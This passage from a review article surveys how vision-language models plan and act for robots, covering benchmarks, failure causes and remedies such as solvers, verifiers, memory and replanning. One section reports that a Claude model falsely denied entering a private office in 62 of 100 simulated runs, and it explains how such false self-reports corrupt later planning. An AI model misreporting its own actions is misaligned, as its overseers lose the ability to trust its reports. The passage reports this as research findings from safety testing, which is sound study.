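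Planning can fail even when movement is easy. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs released in October 2025, a language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner through errands that require no grasping, such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models' main weaknesses were planning a route in several steps and social understanding. These scores predate Astra by almost a year, so they are weak evidence about current planners.

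### What feedback can repair

A model that sees the result of each action can correct mistakes that would ruin a fixed plan. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes CHAIN, a set of physical puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 31.2% of the packing puzzles when it could act and see the result, and 9.1% when it had to give the whole solution at once. A test of one-shot plans would therefore understate what the model can do with feedback, although it still failed more than two thirds of the packing puzzles with feedback.

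Zhang and colleagues tested feedback on eight layouts of a picking-up task that Astra had already solved. They changed what Astra saw or how the arm moved, without explaining the change.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Each movement off by about 10 cm at random | 3 |
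| Directions of movement reversed | 4 |

In one run with reversed directions, Astra noted that it had mixed up forward and back, and it still completed the task. In a run with random errors, an early movement landed far to the right of the object, but later attempts succeeded. Each layout had only one run per change, and some successes may have come from repeated attempts until a movement happened to land well. Still, a plan carried out without visual feedback would rarely succeed with a 10 cm error at every step.

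Showing Astra a worked example didn't help. In 340 matched runs, its success rate was 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from a successful run, and 12.9% with a text version. The team suggests that Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the example's layout.

A model can also use feedback from one attempt in the next. ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system, has a model write a control program, review what went wrong and revise the code. ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that ASPIRE reached 99% on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro with Astra as the model. An OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the result was very good after five iterations, according to Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026).

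Both examples depend on being able to start over. A simulator puts every object back after a failed run, and the painting robot got a new sheet of paper. A kitchen doesn't reset, and some actions there can't be undone. In classical planning terms, these actions remove a fact that no available action can restore. Once the robot has dropped and broken mug A, it can't put the mug in the rack, even though it can see the mistake.

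The model also has to react to feedback precisely and in time. Anthropic tested this by having people and Claude use a robot dog to push a beach ball back to its starting point. With some practice, people steering by hand could nudge the ball gently and correct the robot whenever the ball rolled off course. Claude got the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. In HumanCLAW, models received a new image every half second and still sat down where there was nothing to sit on.

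### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Safety tests show a similar gap between written answers and actions. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues published a comparison of the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models first responded in text, then controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. They were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but did much worse with the robot, often because they didn't understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

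A model that behaves safely in a text scenario but not in the simulator may know the rule and fail to see that it applies. The text describes the surroundings, much as the correct scene descriptions did in the tests of perception, but in the simulator the model has to interpret a camera image. If it misreads the scene, teaching it more about dangerous objects wouldn't fix the problem. The simulator version also requires a long series of movements, so perception may not explain the whole difference. Labelling the objects in the camera image would show how much of the harm comes from perception alone.

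In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. This is false reporting rather than misperception, so better cameras would not prevent it. The figure includes both runs in which the model knew it had entered and runs in which it only suspected so. In the latter, an honest answer would have been that it wasn't sure.

If a robot's controller relies on the model's own report of what it has done, and that report is false, the next plan will start from the wrong state. False reports don't affect the scores on the safety tests in *Embodied First Exam*, because a verifier checks only what physically happens in the simulator.

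Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates. The 30 runs with the knife therefore don't show how often a household robot would do this. The team concludes that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safely a model will behave when it controls a robot.

*SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests the same gap with hazards in a simulated kitchen. In one example, a robot has to wash a butter knife, but there is a phone in the sink, so a safe plan removes the phone first. According to Failure First, models describe such dangers with reasonable accuracy but consistently fail to avoid them when they act.

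Perception errors explain less of the failure here than in the knife scenario, since the models could identify many of the hazards when asked. But asking about hazards also prompts the model to look for them, which an instruction to wash a knife doesn't do. Adding a reminder to check for hazards, without naming any, would show whether the models fail to detect the phone or detect it and proceed anyway.

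Lu, Chen and colleagues point out in *IS-Bench* that tests that check only the final state can miss such risks. A robot that leaves a towel beside a lit hob while it cooks, then turns off the hob and puts the towel away, would pass.

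## What reduces the failures

Each explanation of why these models fail suggests a fix, such as a program that enforces prerequisites or a map that tracks the scene. Researchers have tried most of these fixes, often by adding or removing one part of a system, so their results are also evidence for or against the explanations.

### Leaving the steps to a solver

A classical planner, or solver, works from two files, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file lists the actions with their prerequisites and effects, like the table of actions for the mug task. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to the goal.

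A VLM can judge the facts one at a time or write the whole problem file. Merler and colleagues tested the first option in ViPlan, where the solver uses the VLM's yes-or-no answers to make a plan. The VLM also checks each action's prerequisites before the robot acts and the action's effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match the plan, the system asks the VLM about every visible fact again and makes a new plan. In the direct method, the VLM chooses the actions itself and chooses again after every step.

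The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five open-weight models.

| Method | Blocks, simple | Blocks, medium | Blocks, hard | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM plans directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 27 | 18 |
| VLM judges facts, solver plans | 67 | 47 | 24 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The solver method does better at every level with blocks but worse at every level in the household. With blocks, everything is in view and the questions are easy. The hard part is finding the steps, which the solver does. The household has many more facts to check, and some are hard to judge from one viewpoint, such as whether an object is within reach. Small error rates add up over that many facts. If each answer is correct 97% of the time and the errors are independent, 20 answers are all correct 54% of the time, but 100 answers only 5%.

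A single wrong answer can also stop the robot permanently. If the VLM wrongly marks a prerequisite as unmet, the solver avoids a necessary action, and if the VLM wrongly marks it as met, the robot keeps attempting something impossible. Including the VLM's earlier mistakes in its input hardly changed the results. By contrast, a direct planner can choose to open a cabinet because people usually do, without first establishing every fact about the room.

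*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the second option. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B received pictures, a goal and the domain file. They either wrote a plan directly or used one of five methods to write a problem file for a solver. One of the three tests has 102 arrangements of real blocks, each photographed from four angles with some blur and blocked views, and each takes 12 steps to solve on average. Direct planning almost never succeeded on any of the tests, and all five solver methods did better.

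The models wrote valid PDDL in every problem file but left facts out. GPT-4.1 did best when it described the scene in a caption first. About 75% of the starting facts in its files were then correct, but the files contained only 51% of the facts they needed. The solver treats any missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption), so if a file omits "gripper empty", the solver cannot plan to pick up a mug.

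He and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is vision, not language, but that may be too simple. In one of their examples, a model has to state that a block is on the table and that nothing is on top of it, but it states only one of these facts. It may have seen both and failed to write one down. The team also suggests that direct planning did so badly because these VLMs don't reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better without a solver. The caption method was also among the least token-efficient.

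Solvers may still suit household tasks, despite ViPlan's household result. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* has the VLM explore before any planning begins, opening containers and looking from several positions. The system records an object's location only after several views or a successful interaction confirm it. A language model then writes plans while software blocks any token that would lead to an action with unmet prerequisites, and a search compares the remaining plans. Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld.

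The 4-billion-parameter version scored 32.0 points higher in VirtualHome and 63.4 points higher in ALFWorld than a 27-billion-parameter model that chose actions directly from images. The blocking and the search each solved under a third of the ALFWorld tasks without the other. The method also generated up to four times fewer tokens than extended thinking. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply the action rules. The goals also came from the benchmarks' formal annotations, which a person asking for clean mugs would not provide.

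*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) plans without action rules. A VLM turns an image or text into a list of facts, and a simulator shows what each possible action would change. The method then searches for a plan, favouring states with fewer unmet goals, and it outperforms direct planning by a VLM. Instead of action rules, however, the robot needs a simulator of the room it is in.

Stronger models may also need less structure. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 470,000 simulated trials, mostly of systems in which a VLM writes code to control a robot. Requiring the code to follow a fixed template, such as PDDL, helped Gemini 3.8 Flash. It hurt Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it held back Claude Opus 5.5 when the tasks changed. These templates only set the form of the model's own code, so the result isn't evidence against using a solver with correct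 rules.

### Training on prerequisites and effects

If planners have learned how people describe housework but not what each action changes, examples of prerequisites and effects should help. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* tests this with Causal-Plan-1M, a set of one million questions with answers and worked reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol wrote them from 22,201 first-person video clips, more than 770 hours in total. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages:

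1. 314,000 examples about single steps, covering what an action requires and what it changes.
2. 686,000 examples about longer sequences, covering how one step makes a later one possible.
3. Reinforcement learning on faulty plans, failures and what-if questions, in which GPT-5.6-sol gives partial credit for each requirement that an answer meets.

The table shows scores on Causal-Plan-Bench for the full recipe and for versions with parts left out.

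| Version | Overall | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 33.23 | 33.13 |
| Stage 1 only | 37.08 | 37.67 |
| Stages 1 and 2 mixed together | 39.36 | 41.93 |
| Stages 1 and 2 in order | 42.30 | 39.13 |
| All three stages, without worked reasoning | 40.94 | 41.10 |
| All three stages | 45.28 | 45.17 |

Teaching single steps before sequences added 2.9 points overall. It also lowered robustness, but the third stage more than made up the loss. The worked reasoning mattered more than the third stage, since all three stages without it produced a lower score than the first two with it. Using ten times as many examples in the first two stages raised the score only from 36.98 to 42.30.

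The gains were smaller on tests that the team did not design: 3.46 points on EgoPlan-Bench2, 4.88 on RoboVQA and 4.60 on Cosmos-Reason. The average, 4.3 points, is about a third of the gain on the team's own test. RoboVQA isn't fully independent, because it supplied some of the training video, and the team could only partly check for overlap with outside tests. No robot carried out the trained model's plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether its better answers about prerequisites would lead to fewer failed runs.

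There is some evidence that training a model on questions can improve navigation. In *LightNav-0* (2026), a navigation system built on a model trained in embodied reasoning reached its goal in 63.0% of simulated runs, compared with 60.5% for one built on the original Qwen3-VL. The gain was modest but appeared in all eight test settings.

### More reasoning before the answer

Feng and colleagues compared thinking modes on Plan-Bench and measured average gains of 31.1 points in multi-step planning, 19.4 in temporal reasoning and 15.2 in spatial cognition. Overall gains ranged from 4.9 points for Gemma-4-12B to 32.6 for Kimi-K3. The only loss in any group was 1.5 points, for the small Qwen3.5-2B on spatial questions.

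Reasoning helped least where the answer depends most on the images, as the perception view predicts. But 15 points is still a large gain, so for many spatial questions the visual tokens must have contained evidence that the models failed to use when they answered immediately. Reasoning also makes each answer slower, which these offline questions don't penalise.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning is less reliable. In ViPlan, this lowered the success rate on household tasks from 39% to 23% for VLMs that wrote a complete plan at each step, but made no consistent difference to most other methods. In most of the failures that Merler and colleagues inspected, the model repeated the same thoughts until it reached its 1,024-token limit.

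In navigation, written reasoning can do more to shorten the route than to raise the success rate. *Lost on Campus* (2026) removed the field where Qwen3.5-27B wrote its reasoning before each move. Success fell by 2.9 points, but the average path grew to 48.8 metres, more than three times its previous length. Removing general advice about spatial reasoning from the prompt lowered success more, by 6.7 points, because the model stopped too early.

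Reasoning did not make up for poor coordinates. Lai and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5.5 with high reasoning effort usually failed when it had to state the gripper's position in three dimensions. Giving a VLA a subgoal in words worked far more often. Reasoning also does not supply facts that nobody has observed, and in the tests with missing objects it made some models more likely to include absent objects in their plans.

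### Checks, records and new plans

HumanCLAW compares checking with memory most clearly. Li and colleagues changed one part of the harness at a time and ran Gemma-4-31B on 100 episodes. The standard harness gives the model a text record of its last ten steps and one current image. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Version | Found the target | Reached it | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
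| Standard | 58 | 27 | 18.9 |
| No verifier | 51 | 2 | 0.0 |
| No text record | 65 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Text record of 100 steps | 56 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Two images | 57 | 31 | 9.4 |
| Ten images | 53 | 13 | 3.8 |
| No medium-term goal | 62 | 30 | 0.0 |

The percentages in the last column imply 53 sitting episodes, so 18.9% is ten successes and 9.4% is five. With counts this small, only the drops to zero are clear.

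The verifier checks each proposed action using a short prompt written for that type of action. Li and colleagues added it because the models' spatial reasoning got worse as the record of a run grew longer. Removing it lowered the rate of reaching the target more than any other single change did. Episodes also ended after 48 steps on average instead of 79, which suggests that much of what the verifier does is block premature stops. It increases input tokens per step by about 14%.

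The memory results only partly support the state-tracking view. The model needs some record of what it has done, but extending that record from 10 to 100 steps brought no benefit and nearly tripled the input tokens. Giving the model ten images halved the rate at which it reached the target, so old frames can't replace an up-to-date record.

The right amount of history also depends on the task. Lai and colleagues found that a full video worked better than two frames on RoboMME, which may require the robot to remember where someone hid an object. In HumanCLAW, the next move depends mostly on the current view.

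Another remedy is to replan during the task. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues tested three VLMs in four tabletop settings, with 50 starting positions each. In all 12 combinations of model and setting, a planner that could try again after a failed action placed all the objects more often than a fixed plan did. The average improvement was 21.7%, and seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

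Replanning did not help the models follow the tasks' rules about order. The closed-loop planner did better on these rules in one combination and worse in three, and none of the differences was significant. It had only one chance to replan. A step taken in the wrong order can also succeed physically, and then no failed action triggers replanning.

Replanning more often made little clear difference. Making a new plan after every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were significant. Each new plan can introduce a mistake as well as correct one. Frequent replanning would help more in a busy kitchen than in these scenes, where nothing moved unless the robot moved it. Showing the model its previous plan and which actions had worked was more useful, raising completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, with an average improvement of 28.2%.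 However, it also made models more likely to keep an earlier mistake.

Calling a VLM during the task also makes the robot wait. Lai and colleagues had models write the control code in advance. The code checks the camera and gripper as it runs and retries when something goes wrong. It finished RoboMME episodes in 31 to 35 seconds, compared with 43 to 327 seconds for designs that called the VLM during the run, and it succeeded more often than planners that chose one subgoal at a time.

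### Maps and object detectors

A map is a more compact record than a set of old frames, but it helps only a little on questions about videos. *SpaceMind++* (2026) reports that adding a map inside a model raised its VSI-Bench average from 66.3 to 68.9. In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026), replacing a text record of earlier questions and answers with a top-down map added about 3.3 points. Models can score points on VSI-Bench by exploiting patterns in its questions, so a gain of two or three points on it is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

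The benefit looks larger when the agent has to move. Removing the spatial memory from the navigation system in *SpaceVLN* (2026) lowered success from 53.3% to 37.3%. The memory combines a map of waypoints for the whole route with a record of nearby landmarks. Removing only the map lowered success by 14.4 points, and removing only the landmark record lowered it by 10.4. These losses add up to more than the 16 points lost when both were removed, so the two parts are partly redundant. This is good support for the state-tracking view, because the agent did much worse without a lasting record of where things are.

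In *Map2Thought* (2026), a map with measured positions worked better than a coarse grid of the sort that Gemini drew in the VSI-Bench experiments. Even with a good map, the model still has to reason. The system in *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) builds a measured map for whichever model makes the decisions, and its success rate was 37.2% with Qwen3-VL-235B, 42.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.2% with GPT-5.1.

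In experiments by Lai and colleagues, object detectors helped most when the model received their output before writing code. Models that wrote code from raw images tended to use fragile rules, such as looking for pixels of a certain colour. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded much more often when it was first given boxes around the detected objects. Letting the code call the detector only during the run helped little, perhaps because the model had written the code without knowing what the detector would find.

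Code that calculates gripper positions also needs accurate depth measurements. Its success rate dropped sharply when the system estimated depth from ordinary images. The drop was much smaller for code that passed subgoals to a VLA, because the VLA could use the camera image to correct small errors as the robot moved.

One of the simplest fixes was a short note in the prompt. In a RoboMME task, the robot's "right" is on the left of the image, and stating this in the prompt removed the confusion. This supports the measurement view, because a researcher who saw only the failed runs might have blamed the model's spatial reasoning rather than the incomplete prompt.

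Combining these findings in one harness, without retraining any model, raised success rates by up to 42.8 percentage points. The gains were largest where the trained controller was weak. The VLA π0.5 succeeds more than 95% of the time on LIBERO's standard tasks but only about a quarter of the time when the objects start in new positions. On familiar tasks, the best code passed the task to the VLA.

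The table compares the main remedies. Gains are in percentage points or benchmark points except where the table gives a percentage.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Measured gain | Untested condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM judges facts, solver plans (ViPlan) | Missing prerequisites, wrong order | +37 with blocks, −29 in the household | Real robot movements |
| Exploration, then constrained search | Objects out of sight, missing prerequisites | +32.0 and +63.4 over a larger model that acts directly | Homes without ready-made action rules |
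| Training on Causal-Plan-1M | Missing prerequisites, misjudged effects | +12.1 on its own test, +3.5 to +4.9 on others | Any robot execution |
| Thinking mode (Plan-Bench) | Errors in multi-step plans | +31.1 planning, +19.4 temporal, +15.2 spatial | Tasks where the scene changes during the wait |
| Action verifier (HumanCLAW) | Stopping too early, walking into obstacles | +25 in reaching the target | Models other than Gemma-4-31B |
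| Replanning after a failed action | Misplaced objects | 21.7% average improvement in placing all objects | Scenes that change on their own |
| Showing the previous plan | New mistakes when replanning | 28.2% average improvement in completion | Scenes that change on their own |
| Spatial memory (*SpaceVLN*) | Losing track of places | +16.0 in navigation success | Tasks that require handling objects |
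| Object boxes before coding | Wrong object locations | Marked gain for Claude Opus 5.5 | Plans written in words instead of code |
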